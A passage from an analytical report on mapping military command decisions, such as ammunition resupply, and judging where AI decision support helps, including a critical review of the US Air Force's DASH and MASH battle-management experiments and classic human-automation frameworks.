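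The analyst should draw the shortcuts on the ladder and note what makes each one safe. The shortcut to the north depot works only while the bridge on that road is standing. If the bridge has collapsed, the supply officer needs the information on the rungs she usually skips, such as stock at other depots and how long the battery can wait. Software that displays only "north depot, six trucks" would be convenient on most days, but it would leave out this information when she needs it.

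A headquarters needs more than one ladder, though. Leedom and Eggleston (2005), in *The Simulation of Sensemaking and Knowledge Management*, warn against modelling military command as a single decision-maker or a one-way flow from observation to action. For resupply, the analyst would draw a ladder for each decision and connect them. Some connections run backwards, as when the transport staff say they have only four trucks and the supply officer has to reconsider which batteries to serve.

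### Who can do each step, and who can help

The ladder is meant to leave out who does the work. Interdependence analysis adds this. It comes from coactive design, an approach to building robots that work closely with people, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues set out in *Coactive Design* (2014).

Their table starts with a hierarchical task analysis in the left-hand columns. The analyst adds the knowledge, skills and resources that each task requires, then considers different arrangements of one performer and one or more helpers. The analyst rates both roles with the same four colours, which have different meanings for each. For a performer, green means able to do the task, yellow means not fully reliable, orange means some ability but not enough, and red means no ability. For a helper, green means help could make the work more efficient, yellow means help could make it more reliable,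 orange means the performer can't do the task without help, and red means no help is possible.

Part of a table for resupply software might look like this.

| What the step requires | Software as performer | Person as helper |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up the reported stock | Green: it can do this alone | Red: there is nothing useful to add |
| Spotting an out-of-date count | Yellow: it will miss some | Yellow: the battery's sergeant can count again |
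| Finding a passable road | Orange: it has a road map but no report of last night's bomb damage | Orange: the convoy commander must supply the missing information |

Johnson and colleagues call the need for road information a hard dependency, because the step will fail without it. The sergeant's recount is a soft dependency, because it improves the result but isn't strictly necessary. They suspect that handling soft dependencies well often separates great teams from good ones.

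The analyst then swaps the roles, so that the supply officer is the performer and the software helps. The software could flag any battery that has been firing but whose count has not changed. A team that asked only which steps to automate might never think of this modest feature.

For each useful relationship, the designers work out what the two sides need from each other under three headings. Observability means the supply officer can see how old each count is. Predictability means she knows when the software will stop using an old count. Directability means she can tell the software to ignore a battery's figure until the sergeant has counted again.

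Each remedy can create another dependency. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who relies on a guide dog to navigate and so must also be able to direct it. Similarly, a recount helps only if the sergeant has a working way to send it.

The colours are judgements, so two analysts may well rate the same software differently. Johnson and colleagues tested their approach in DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest with 26 teams and three tasks for simulated disaster robots. Success there would be weak evidence that the approach suits a logistics staff, whose work involves more people and much less agreement about what counts as a good result. Still, the approach takes little effort and helps analysts avoid assuming that each step belongs entirely to a person or a machine.

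### Turning the results into a register

The analyst can now combine the findings in a register with one row for each decision point. A full register would include every part of a decision point, such as the deadline and whether anyone can undo the decision. The shorter version below shows who makes each decision, what controls it and which data could mislead the decider. The deciders named are plausible but would vary between units.

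| Step | Question | Decider | Controlling processes | Data faults to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecast | How many shells will each battery need? | Artillery planner | Fire plan; limits on ammunition use | Targets added after the forecast |
| 2. Stock | Is this count good enough to act on? | Supply officer | LOGSTAT format and reporting times | Incomplete, inaccurate or old reports |
| 3. Order | Which battery goes short if there is not enough? | Brigade commander | The commander's priorities | Depot stock and shells in transit held in separate files |
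| 3. Order | When should the draft become an order? | Officer with approval authority | Approval rule; delivery schedule | Draft based on an old count |
| 4. Delivery | Which trucks and road should the convoy use? | Transport planner | Permission to cross other units' areas | Missing reports of damage or enemy activity |
| 4. Delivery | Should the convoy turn back if the road is blocked? | Convoy commander | Recall rules; radio procedure | Battery's new position not passed on |

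Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco document the fault in step 2 more directly than the others. The poor reputation of LOGSTAT reports is reason enough to list them in the register, but it doesn't establish an error rate. An analyst could estimate one by comparing a few weeks of reports with physical counts. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that units often treat the data in their own files as local administrative information. The other entries are plausible faults for the analyst to investigate.

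The data fault column is useful because a fault in one row can cause harm in another. The six-hour-old count looks harmless when it enters at step 2. At step 3 it makes the battery seem less urgent than its neighbours, so at step 4 the trucks go somewhere else. Anyone investigating the late delivery would probably start with the transport staff, even though they did nothing wrong.

The Army Software Factory's LOG TAK project is working on digital stock reporting to make reports faster and more accurate. It may well reduce typing mistakes and delays, but a person will still need to count the shells.

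The row about when a draft becomes an order is included mainly because of software that nobody has built yet. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose that Maven could keep an ammunition order up to date, ready for the appropriate commander to review and send at any time. At present, compiling the order takes so much effort that this work largely determines when it goes out. If a complete draft were always available, someone would have to decide whether to send it now or wait for the next battery's figures. Automating the writing would therefore make timing a separate decision, which would have its own deadline and could go wrong in its own way.

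For step 4, they propose a planning tool like those that parcel companies use, which could produce a delivery plan in minutes. They acknowledge that UPS does not deliver under fire. A parcel company's software can assume a road is open unless someone reports otherwise, but a convoy commander would want to know when anyone last drove down it.

### Whether experts choose at all

Klein's own research raises a serious objection to this kind of register. He and his colleagues conducted more than 150 interviews with experienced decision-makers, including fire commanders and tank platoon leaders. Klein and MacGregor write that "experts rarely report considering more than one option". If the supply officer sends trucks from the north depot without considering any other, a row that lists three depots may describe a comparison she never made.

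In Klein's recognition-primed decision model, an expert recognises a situation as typical and thinks of a typical response. In the simplest case, the expert acts on it immediately. With more time, the expert first imagines carrying it out and looks for problems. If it won't work, the expert changes it or moves on to the next response that comes to mind. One rescue commander who had to reach an unconscious woman on an overpass considered his options one at a time, without comparing them with one another. He saw that the usual harness would fail, rejected a second piece of equipment, then pictured using a ladder belt and went ahead.

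The register describes the situation, while Klein's model describes a person's thinking. Klein and MacGregor define a decision point as a moment when someone could have chosen an alternative, including one that a less experienced person might have picked. The south depot was available whether or not the supply officer thought of it, and if the bridge was down, it was the right choice.

An expert asked "What other options did you consider?" may name some that occurred to them only during the interview, so the register should separate these from the options they considered at the time. If the rules allowed only one action, the row describes a task and should be removed from the list of decisions.

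A software designer who gives the supply officer a table comparing three depots on cost and speed is helping with a comparison she doesn't make. She might get more from a warning that tonight is unusual because the bridge is down. Klein and MacGregor's evidence comes largely from people's own accounts of decisions they made under time pressure, so it applies better to a convoy commander at a roadblock than to a planner forecasting 72 hours ahead. The Army's formal planning process requires staffs to compare courses of action, but that doesn't guarantee they do it with an open mind.

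### Dividing up a team's work

A different problem is that a team's performance "is not decomposable to, or an aggregation of, individual performances", according to *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter in a 2021 report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The chapter separates taskwork, the skill and knowledge a job requires, from teamwork, which is how people coordinate and adapt to one another.

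Suppose the forecast and the order are right and the convoy arrives on time, but the battery moved two hours earlier and nobody told the driver. The guns still have no shells, but a register that scored each row separately would show no errors, because everyone did their own step correctly.

This is a good reason not to add up scores from the rows and call the total team performance, but a weaker reason not to make the register, which is meant to help explain poor performance. An earlier National Academies text on system development points out that overall results can't explain why a system performs badly. Developers also need measures at lower levels, and human work is broken down from goals into tasks and then subtasks. A commander should judge the resupply team by whether the guns have shells and, if they don't, use the register to find out why.

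The analyst can also give handovers their own rows, since they have deciders and deadlines like any other decision. If the battery has moved, for example, the row would show who tells the convoy, by when, and how that person knows the driver heard.

The map will still miss some teamwork. Studies cited by the National Academies found that the most successful military tactical teams communicated in ways that helped one another and took on extra tasks when necessary. A sergeant who calls about the shell count may mention that the battery expects to move. If software collects the count automatically, the supply officer gets a better number but no longer has that conversation. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco reasonably see such calls as a burden that software could reduce, but before removing a call, someone should listen to a few and write down what people mention besides the count.

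### Checking the map

The analyst can check the register by observing an exercise. Observers sit with the staff and, without looking at the register, write down each decision someone makes. If they record 50 decisions and only 38 have a row, the register has missed 12. Rows that nobody used need closer review, because they may be mistakes or may cover rare emergencies. The exercise also has to include the work being mapped. For example, if the shells exist only on paper, the exercise will reveal little about decisions involving trucks and roads.

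An analyst can observe decisions more closely in a simulation. Richters, Schraagen and Heerkens (2015), in *Assessing the Structure of Non-Routine Decision Processes in Airline Operations Control*, staged an unfamiliar disruption for airline controllers, asked them to think aloud and mapped what they said onto the decision ladder. An analyst could run the same exercise with a logistics staff, using a collapsed bridge and a false stock count. The analyst would hear their reasoning as it happened instead of relying on their memory, but some people work differently when they have to talk.

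The analyst can test whether the register explains a failure by replaying a real shortage that wasn't used to build it. The analyst reconstructs the timeline from message logs and stock records. People who don't know the outcome then go through it, seeing only what the staff could see at each point. If the cause of the shortage has no row, the register needs one. If the cause has a row that seemed unimportant, the analyst should reconsider that row's deadline or data faults.

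A second group of experts should draw the chain from the same goal and end point, without seeing the first version. Klein and MacGregor note that experts may be unwilling to disagree with each other for professional reasons, so a group that sees a finished map may simply approve it. The two groups should meet only after both have finished. Where their maps differ, one group may have made a mistake or their units may work differently, and averaging the maps would not describe any real unit.

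None of these checks can fully validate a map of work that hasn't started. Elix and Naikar (2008) faced this problem with a future Australian airborne early warning aircraft, because analysts had mainly used decision ladders to model existing systems and had no established way to draw them for new ones. The resupply software that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose raises the same problem. An analyst can map today's process from evidence, but a map of the process with the software is a prediction. The analyst should keep the two maps separate and redraw the second after staff have used a prototype in an exercise.

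## The US Air Force's map of command decisions and the experiments built on it

The US Air Force's Transformational Model for Decision Advantage divides command and control into 52 separate choices, called "subfunctions". The service started from what people ought to do, whereas analysts who rely on interviews and exercises map what people do now. It uses the model to set problems for software developers, then times battle managers with and without the software. In one experiment, officials judged 97 percent of the best AI tool's plans viable, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made.

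### Where the model came from

In January 2022 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall asked for measurable improvements to command and control, and the job went to the Advanced Battle Management System Cross-Functional Team. Brigadier General Daniel Clayton, one of its leaders, said in the Mitchell Institute's *Fireside Chat* that the team began by asking what people meant by "command and control". He said the armed services practised it so differently that he learned to treat it as a sensitive subject.

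DefenseScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management* reports that modellers who observed Air Force commands in the Pacific and Europe could describe how each one worked but not whether it worked well. The model therefore describes what anyone managing a battle has to get done, which its developer, Colonel Zall, called the "must do". He distinguished this from the "as is" (current practice) and the "to be" (what the Air Force plans to acquire).

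The first version of the map covered only battle management, which it divided into 13 subfunctions. AFCEA's *Air Force Pursues ABMS Modeling Effort* gives "search domain" and "apply priorities" as examples. By early 2024 the team had added 12 subfunctions for planning. DefenseScoop counted 52 in 2025. They fall under battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management, which still has 13.

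Each subfunction is a type of decision, so a crew may repeat it hundreds of times. Clayton suggested that the first 12 hours of a war in the Pacific might require tens of thousands of planning and battle management decisions, all of which would fit into the 25 subfunctions the team had at the time.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024) presents the 13 battle management subfunctions as deductions from five assumptions:

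- No two things are in the same state at the same time.
- Forces are unevenly spread.
- The situation changes over time.
- Information is incomplete and inaccurate.
- Missions are complex and resources are limited.

All five assumptions are also true of a busy hospital, so they can't by themselves produce a step that matches weapons to targets, or a total of exactly 13 steps. Somebody had to judge where one decision ends and the next begins. That judgement may well be good, but the laboratory also calls the model universal across periods, places, organisations and doctrines, and the five assumptions don't support that claim.

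### From a target to a plan

Most of the experiments have used one or more of three consecutive subfunctions. Suppose a crew finds a mobile missile launcher parked near a village.

In "perceive actionable entity", the crew works out which actions against the launcher are possible, permissible and desirable, and how long the opportunity will last. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025) defines the output, a "BattleEffect", as a change to something on the battlefield, with the limits that apply and a time window. Here it might be "put the launcher out of action by 14:40 without damaging the village". The laboratory's definition of this step also covers things to rescue, refuel or resupply, although DefenseScoop describes it as deciding whether an object should become a target.

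"Match effectors" means choosing an effector, which is a unit, aircraft, ship or weapon system that could bring about the change. The requirements in the 2025 solicitation for software to support this step, copied on the contracts site BidNet Direct, are roughly as follows.

| Part | What the software works with or does | In the launcher example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The desired effect, the available effectors, what each can deliver and how uncertain all this is | The 14:40 deadline; two fighters, a bomber and a destroyer; a fuel report that is 20 minutes old |
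| Reasoning | Finds matches that people could plausibly carry out | All three have a weapon that can reach the launcher |
| Reasoning | Applies the operational limits | The bomber may use only its smallest bomb near the village |
| Reasoning | Estimates how the matches compare and how sure the comparison is | Time to strike and chance of success for each |
| Reasoning | Exposes gaps and conflicts | Another crew has asked for the same fighters |
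| Output | A partially ordered set of matches | The fighters rank above the destroyer; the bomber has no rank against either |

The last row describes a partial order, which, unlike a ranked list, can leave some options unranked against each other. Suppose the fighters can strike in 12 minutes with an 80 percent chance of success, the destroyer in 20 minutes with a 70 percent chance, and the bomber in 6 minutes with a 60 percent chance. The fighters rank above the destroyer because they are faster and more likely to succeed. The bomber is faster than both but less likely to succeed, so the partial order does not rank it against either.

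The developers built tools that gave operators a ranked list of options. To rank them, somebody has to decide how many minutes saved would justify a 20-point drop in the chance of success. Officials say the tools ranked options by the commander's intent, but an intent such as "stop the launches" doesn't specify that trade-off, so whoever writes the ranking rule has to.

Once the crew has chosen the fighters, the "generate battle courses of action" step determines what else the fighters need, such as a tanker, an aircraft to jam enemy radar and a route home. The result is a web of linked events with several possible paths, and the usefulness, cost and risk of each.

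The laboratory calls the 13 subfunctions "distinct and orthogonal", meaning that they don't overlap, but in practice they depend on each other. If the only tanker is two hours away, the fighters were a bad match, and the crew has to go back to matching effectors. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025) also blurs the line between matching effectors and generating courses of action, probably by accident, because its description of the second begins with the definition of the first, copied word for word.

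A BattleEffect's time window gives the crew a deadline, but a headquarters that uses the model still has to add who decides.

### What crews should do and what they do now

A model of what crews should do is useful because software designed around current practice may only help a crew do the wrong thing faster. The model also gives developers a common standard for comparing systems. The Department of the Air Force's *REQUEST FOR INFORMATION (RFI) Transformational Model* (2023) required a quantitative way to compare how well different systems perform the same function, which is hard if every headquarters defines the function differently.

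The drawback is that observation can no longer show that the model is wrong. If an experienced crew goes straight from spotting the launcher to sending the fighters, an observer can't tell whether the crew skipped a necessary step or the model includes an unnecessary one. Zall reasonably calls the model a theory that makes experiments possible, but the experiments mainly test software. Finding that a tool for matching effectors helps a crew doesn't show that battle management has 13 parts.

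The Air Force could test the model itself by giving some developers the model and others only access to the operators, allowing both groups the same two weeks, and then comparing their tools. The official accounts of the experiments describe no such comparison, although one says the results "validated" the model.

The choice of model also affects the scores, because the experiments count outputs that the model defines, such as BattleEffects and courses of action. A crew that carried out the first workable response it thought of, as Klein's experts often did, would score badly on the number of options, even if that response was excellent.

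### The experiments and their dates

The main series of experiments is called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each sprint, developers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas writing software for a simulated battle while operators try it and tell them what is wrong with it.

| Event | Date | Subfunction | Software teams | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint week | September 2024 | Generate battle courses of action | Companies, number not stated | US Air Force |
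| DASH 1 | March–April 2025 | Perceive actionable entity | Four companies, one military team | US and Canadian |
| DASH 2 | July 2025 | Match effectors | Six companies, one military team | US Air Force |
| DASH 3 | September 2025 | Generate battle courses of action | Six companies, one military team | US, Canadian and British |
| MASH | May 2026 | All three in sequence | Six companies, one military team | US Air Force and Space Force |
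| DASH, reported in September 2026 | July 2026 | Probably "posture and sustain assets" | Several companies | US Air Force and Space Force |

Sources disagree on the dates of DASH 2 and DASH 3, apparently because some outlets used the dates when the Air Force announced the results. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* dates DASH 2 to September 2025 and DASH 3 to December. But a DefenseScoop reporter watched part of DASH 2 in July, and Nesbitt's (2025) *Human-Machine Teaming boosts battle management speed and accuracy* dates a photograph of DASH 3 to 24 September. The Air Force posted that photograph in December. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* dates DASH 3 to early 2026, when the official release came out.

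### From the 2024 sprint to DASH 2

The team had tested software for matching effectors as early as December 2023. Clayton said it "definitively" improved on an earlier baseline but gave no figure.

The sprint week of 9–13 September 2024 had a more formal design. Developers had three days to refine their software, and operators then used it in experiments for two days. The laboratory wanted to know how fast and accurate the human-machine team was, how confident the operator was, and whether it was possible to measure a plan's usefulness, cost and risk. Its hypothesis was that changing the software would change the team's average performance and how much that performance varied. This hypothesis is hard to disprove, because software that made performance much worse would also confirm it. Brown, in *Air Force plans to add 'science' to the 'art' of war*, called the model's results in several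 experiments promising but again gave no figures.

DASH 1 was the first experiment with numerical results. Battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then through similar scenarios with the new software. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the human-machine team's average decision time fell sevenfold. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

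Only the sevenfold figure measures people and software working together. The others measure the software's output alone, which people would still have to read before using it in a battle. The crews also did the run without the software first, so they had more practice by the time they used it. Practice probably accounts for some of the gain, though it is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster. Having half the crews start with the software would have shown how much practice contributed.

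DASH 2 moved on to matching effectors. Operators ran 45-minute simulations in which a tasking order arrived and the software produced a ranked list of options, often with an explanation. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that the options included Army missile defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations, which many operators had rarely had to consider.

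The best argument for the software is that it can suggest options an operator might overlook. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said that when he needs a sensor on something, he thinks first of the RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft, though a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. A tool that suggests the satellite improves his options even if it takes five minutes. But he also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, so he may not notice when a suggestion about one of them is wrong.

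The DASH 2 solicitation set five questions, and officials' published answers are uneven.

| Question | What officials and participants reported |
|---|---|
| How many decision opportunities does the team recognise or miss? | No figure |
| How fast can the human-machine team decide? | The software made recommendations in under ten seconds, 16 times faster than people |
| How accurate are the team's decisions? | The software made errors at about the human rate |
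| How confident is the operator in the team's solution? | Favourable comments from individuals |
| Which technical requirements matter besides what the software has to do? | Developers struggled to combine data from different sources |

The answers to the second and third questions, which are about the team, describe the software. The speed figures are also hard to reconcile. If the software took less than ten seconds and was 16 times faster, people must have needed less than 2 minutes 40 seconds. But Senior Airman Besner Carranza, who took part, told DefenseScoop that the process took about ten minutes in the baseline run. He may have been timing the whole task while officials timed one part of it. If so, the figure of 16 is a poor guide to how much sooner a crew could act.

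The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An operator who spent 72 seconds on each solution, the time per decision implied by the Army's goal for Maven, would need six hours to check the options for one problem. In practice she will look at only the first few, so how well the tool ranks the options matters far more than how many it produces.

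One company's recommendations were valid only about 70 percent of the time. Officials said that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent, which is encouraging for two weeks' work, but that figure is a projection and would need another test to confirm it.

### Testing the DASH 3 headline

In DASH 3, seven software teams were asked to help operators produce complete courses of action. Colonel John Ohlund, the cross-functional team's director, reported that the software could generate them in under a minute, and that 97 percent of the best system's courses of action were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of theirs met that standard. These initial results come from the official release on DVIDS.

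Comparing the best system with typical human results overstates the software's advantage. If all seven tools were equally good, each producing a valid plan 85 percent of the time, and scorers checked 30 plans from each, the highest score would still average about 93 percent by chance. Luck can't explain the whole gap between 48 and 97 percent, but the release omits the other six scores. A headquarters choosing software would want to know if the middle tool scored 70 percent. A fair comparison would be between the middle tool and the middle crew, or between the best tool and the best crew.

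The two percentages also describe the share of options that were valid, but a commander carries out only one. Suppose a crew thinks of four plans, each with an independent 48 percent chance of being valid. The chance that at least one is valid is about 93 percent. If the crew can recognise a valid plan, it will usually choose one despite its poor score. If it can't, software whose options are valid 97 percent of the time would help a great deal, but the crew wouldn't catch the invalid 3 percent. The release doesn't give the more useful figure, which is how often crews chose a valid plan with and without the software.

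A similar problem affects the times. The software's minute covers generating a plan, but the operator still has to read it, check it and often change it. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a foundation to build on. If finishing the plan takes her eight minutes, the team needs about nine, which is still less than half of 19. (The release's claim of "up to 90% faster" doesn't quite fit its own figures either. Going from 19 minutes to under one is a cut of about 95 percent.)

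Weather is the most obvious gap in the test. The simulation couldn't fully represent it, so organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield by hand, a method called white carding. SIGNAL Media reported that weather was a key focus of DASH 3, but Ohlund said it wasn't a primary one. Software without weather data can class a plan as valid even if it routes a tanker through a thunderstorm. The release doesn't specify whether scorers took the announced weather into account, so weather could have affected the 97 percent figure considerably or not at all.

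It also leaves out how many plans the scorers judged, what "viable" required, and whether the scorers knew which plans came from software. The human score of 48 percent needs explaining, because these were trained battle managers. The task may have been hard. It may also have required them to plan with space and cyber capabilities they seldom use, in which case part of the gap reflects a lack of training with them.

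Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations, which the release defines as incorrect or irrelevant outputs from AI. But 3 percent of even the best tool's plans were invalid, and those should probably count under that definition. He presumably meant something narrower, such as invented units or airfields.

Most of these objections would not overturn the finding that the software generates options faster, because the gap is so large and earlier events also suggest it. The claim about quality has much weaker support. Officials put the software's errors at about the human level in DASH 1 and DASH 2. The third event had a different task, and the software's large lead there is based on one tool out of seven.

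More detailed results would settle much of this. The 711th Human Performance Wing, an Air Force research unit that worked on the experiments, collected data on performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2. In its notices, the laboratory promised results to government stakeholders, and in 2024 also to participants, but not to the public. Scores for every tool and crew, even without company names, would be enough to check the headline result.

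The release also reports that trust in the software "steadily increased" during DASH 3. Many operators arrived sceptical, and Nguyen said she trusted the software more after seeing it produce useful starting points. The release describes no other operator's change of mind and gives no survey scores, although operator confidence was one of the official questions for DASH 3 as well. The account is believable, since people often warm to a tool that saves them time, but whether operators should trust the software more depends on how often it is right.

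### MASH and the experiment of July 2026

High scores on separate steps don't guarantee a high score on the whole chain. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73 percent of the time. A crew may catch some errors between steps, but a bad match can also end up in a detailed plan that makes it look better than it is.

The Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or MASH, was the first event in the series to test such a chain. Over two weeks in May 2026, operators used tools from different companies for the three subfunctions. An "orchestrator" built by the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools, and a common interface showed operators the same screens whichever company's software was running. In *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, Henley treats this integration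 as a major breakthrough. It matters for buyers because the Air Force could replace one company's tool without replacing the others.

In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said only that decisions were significantly faster and that analysis was continuing. Captain Adam Sochia, an operator, said that one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour the week before, and that with the software they could complete five or six in that time. That is roughly ten minutes per tasking.

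His estimate is more useful than it looks because it seems to include the time operators spend. A five- or sixfold gain is close to the sevenfold gain in DASH 1 and far below the 19-fold or greater gain that the DASH 3 times imply, as one would expect if operators spend most of the remaining time reading and checking. But the estimate is one man's recollection, and he had a week's practice in between. The developers also improved the software that week, so his figure doesn't separate the effect of practice from that of the software.

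The latest event took place in July 2026, judging by a U.S. Air Force photograph dated 23 July. The official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, came out on 8 September. The event probably covered the subfunction "posture and sustain assets", since G2Xchange (2026) lists a DASH solicitation on it with proposals due in early June. A member of the Space Force led the crew, and the scenario included logistics and rules of engagement that changed during the run.

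The laboratory also introduced software that assessed each run as it happened, both with and without the companies' tools. Developers and operators could see the measurements immediately, which should make it quicker to find out what helps. Immediate feedback also makes it easier to tune a tool to the test, so the final runs should use scenarios the developers haven't seen.

Henley's account gives no performance figures. Researchers concluded from their data and observations that battle managers in air and space face the same basic mental challenges of combining a lot of information and setting priorities under time pressure. That is plausible, but so general that any other finding would be surprising, and it doesn't show that the same software will suit both.

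Ohlund said the event focused on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what an opponent does, and that crews will increasingly face problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to war than a list of targets is, but they will be harder to score because two competent officers may disagree about whether to risk a tanker now or keep it for tomorrow. Researchers can still time the crew and record whether it noticed that the rules had changed, but the percentage of "valid" plans would depend heavily on which officer marked them.

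## How to choose the steps that AI should support

The simplest way to choose which decision points should get AI support is to ask whether a person or a machine would handle each one better. Ten psychologists drew up a list for making this comparison in 1951, and designers have used versions of it ever since. The list is a reasonable starting point, but it leaves out how the operator's work changes when a machine takes over part of it.

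### What people and machines do better

In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, which advised the US board that developed air navigation equipment, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) compared people with the machines of the day. They thought people were better at detecting faint light and sound, recognising patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from examples to a general rule, and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once.

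Engineers use the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"), to divide tasks between people and machines according to what each does better. Few people would object to dividing ammunition resupply this way, with software adding up the stock reports and the brigade commander choosing which battery gets less than it needs.

Parts of the list are out of date. To illustrate human pattern recognition, Fitts and colleagues pointed out that you can pick out your own car when it is dusty, badly lit and at an odd angle, and that engineers had built nothing so versatile. Image classifiers can now do this fairly well, and they do it by generalising from examples, which the list also counted as a human strength. Fitts and colleagues had warned that nobody could foresee what machines would eventually do.

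Anyone who draws up such a list today should therefore name the system and the date. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about military debates. People often criticise "AI" in general, they argue, although a fault in one kind of system may not exist in another. A face-recognition tool and a platform that combines satellite and radar feeds can fail for different reasons. Nobody can say whether AI is better than a targeting analyst without specifying the software, the images and the question to be answered.

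The warnings in the 1951 report have lasted better than its list. Fitts and colleagues concluded that people are poor monitors because they get bored during long quiet periods and sometimes fall asleep. They also saw that a controller can't take over sensibly in an emergency unless they were following the traffic just beforehand. They preferred to have machines monitor people, for example with equipment that stops a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that sponsored the work, expected readers to dispute this view and thought research could settle it.

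Some AI support may give people the work they do worst. An analyst who used to search drone video for vehicles may now wait for the software to draw a box around one. She has less to do, but she still has to notice when the software misses a vehicle.

### Automating a step changes the work around it

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject altogether the use of lists to divide tasks between people and machines. Such lists treat automation as substitution, as though a machine could take over one step without changing the rest of the job. They argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

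Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. One reason is that designers often leave the operator responsible for whatever the automation can't handle. Suppose a clerk checks 200 stock reports a day, of which 10 are odd, and software takes over the 190 ordinary ones. This saves her hours, but she learned what an ordinary report looks like by checking them. Her replacement will see only the odd reports and will have less experience for judging them.

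This objection is right about the consequences of automation, but a headquarters with money for one tool still has to decide where to use it, and comparing people with machines helps. Dekker and Woods show that the comparison can't be the last step. The team also has to predict how the tool will change the clerk's work, then check the prediction with a prototype.

### Four functions, each with its own level

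Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a job into four functions and give each its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, rather than simply choosing between person and machine. For a crew that watches for air attack, the functions might look like this.

| Function | Low level of automation | High level of automation |
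|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The operator points the radar | Software points the radar and filters what it returns |
| Analysing information | The screen shows each aircraft's speed and altitude | Software labels each aircraft hostile or friendly |
| Selecting a decision | Software lists every weapon in range | Software picks the weapon and the moment to fire |
| Acting | The operator enters each command | Software sends the commands |

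For the third function, engineers often use a ten-level scale, which appears in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998). At the lowest level, the operator does everything. As the levels rise, the software offers all the options, then a few, then only one, and then carries out that one if the operator approves. At the next level, the software acts unless the operator objects within a limited time. At the highest levels, it acts first and gives the operator less and less information about what it did.

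The air defence systems of the 1980s had a high level of automation for taking action, while Maven has a high level for gathering and analysing information.

In this model, designers judge a proposed level of automation mainly by its effects on the operator's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skills. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares the trade-off to a tree, which falls harder the taller it grows. The more the automation does, the more it helps when it is correct and the more it hurts when it fails. An operator who has spent a month approving the software's first choice will be slower to notice a wrong one than an operator who has been choosing from a list.

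The model is more useful as a vocabulary than as a source of predictions. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation, agree with critics that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The four functions also overlap. Software that labels an aircraft "hostile, attacking" has only done analysis, but it may leave the captain little to decide. The Vincennes case shows how much one wrong identification can determine the decision that follows. A team that chooses a low level of automation for decisions should therefore check that a high level for analysis doesn't effectively settle them in advance.

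### A bounded task and data that match it

In 2025 CSET published a framework for commanders to use in examining an AI-DSS's scope, its data and its interaction with the people who use it. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) had set out the same three areas a year earlier. The framework is meant for judging a whole system, so it helps to turn it into five narrower criteria when judging a single decision point. The task should be stable and bounded, the data should resemble the cases the software will handle, and the operator should have time to check the output. Errors should do little harm or be reversible, and the person and the software should make different errors.

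The criterion about the task comes from CSET's question about scope. A viewshed tool uses an image of the terrain to work out which areas are visible from a given point. A sniper team, for example, can use one to learn which parts of a valley are hidden from a rooftop. The tool meets the criterion because its task is always the same and someone can check the result by standing on the roof.

Some companies have demonstrated a "battle buddy", a language model that generates text from patterns in a vast body of writing. An operator might ask it to identify an enemy unit, look up facts about a country, propose courses of action and send commands to a drone. Probasco and colleagues don't object to language models as such, but they want each one to have a defined set of tested tasks, which the battle buddy lacks. In a general chat window, an operator can move from a tested task to an untested one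 with no change on the screen.

Even a narrow task can be unstable. In 2020, models that had successfully predicted shopping and traffic began to fail when the pandemic changed people's habits. War changes habits faster, and the enemy makes some of these changes deliberately.

The criterion about data corresponds to CSET's second area. Predicting where a ballistic missile will land meets this criterion because the missile follows well-understood physical laws and engineers can test the model against real flights. Short-range weather forecasting also meets it because forecasters have enormous quantities of measurements from the same atmosphere they are predicting, although their forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead.

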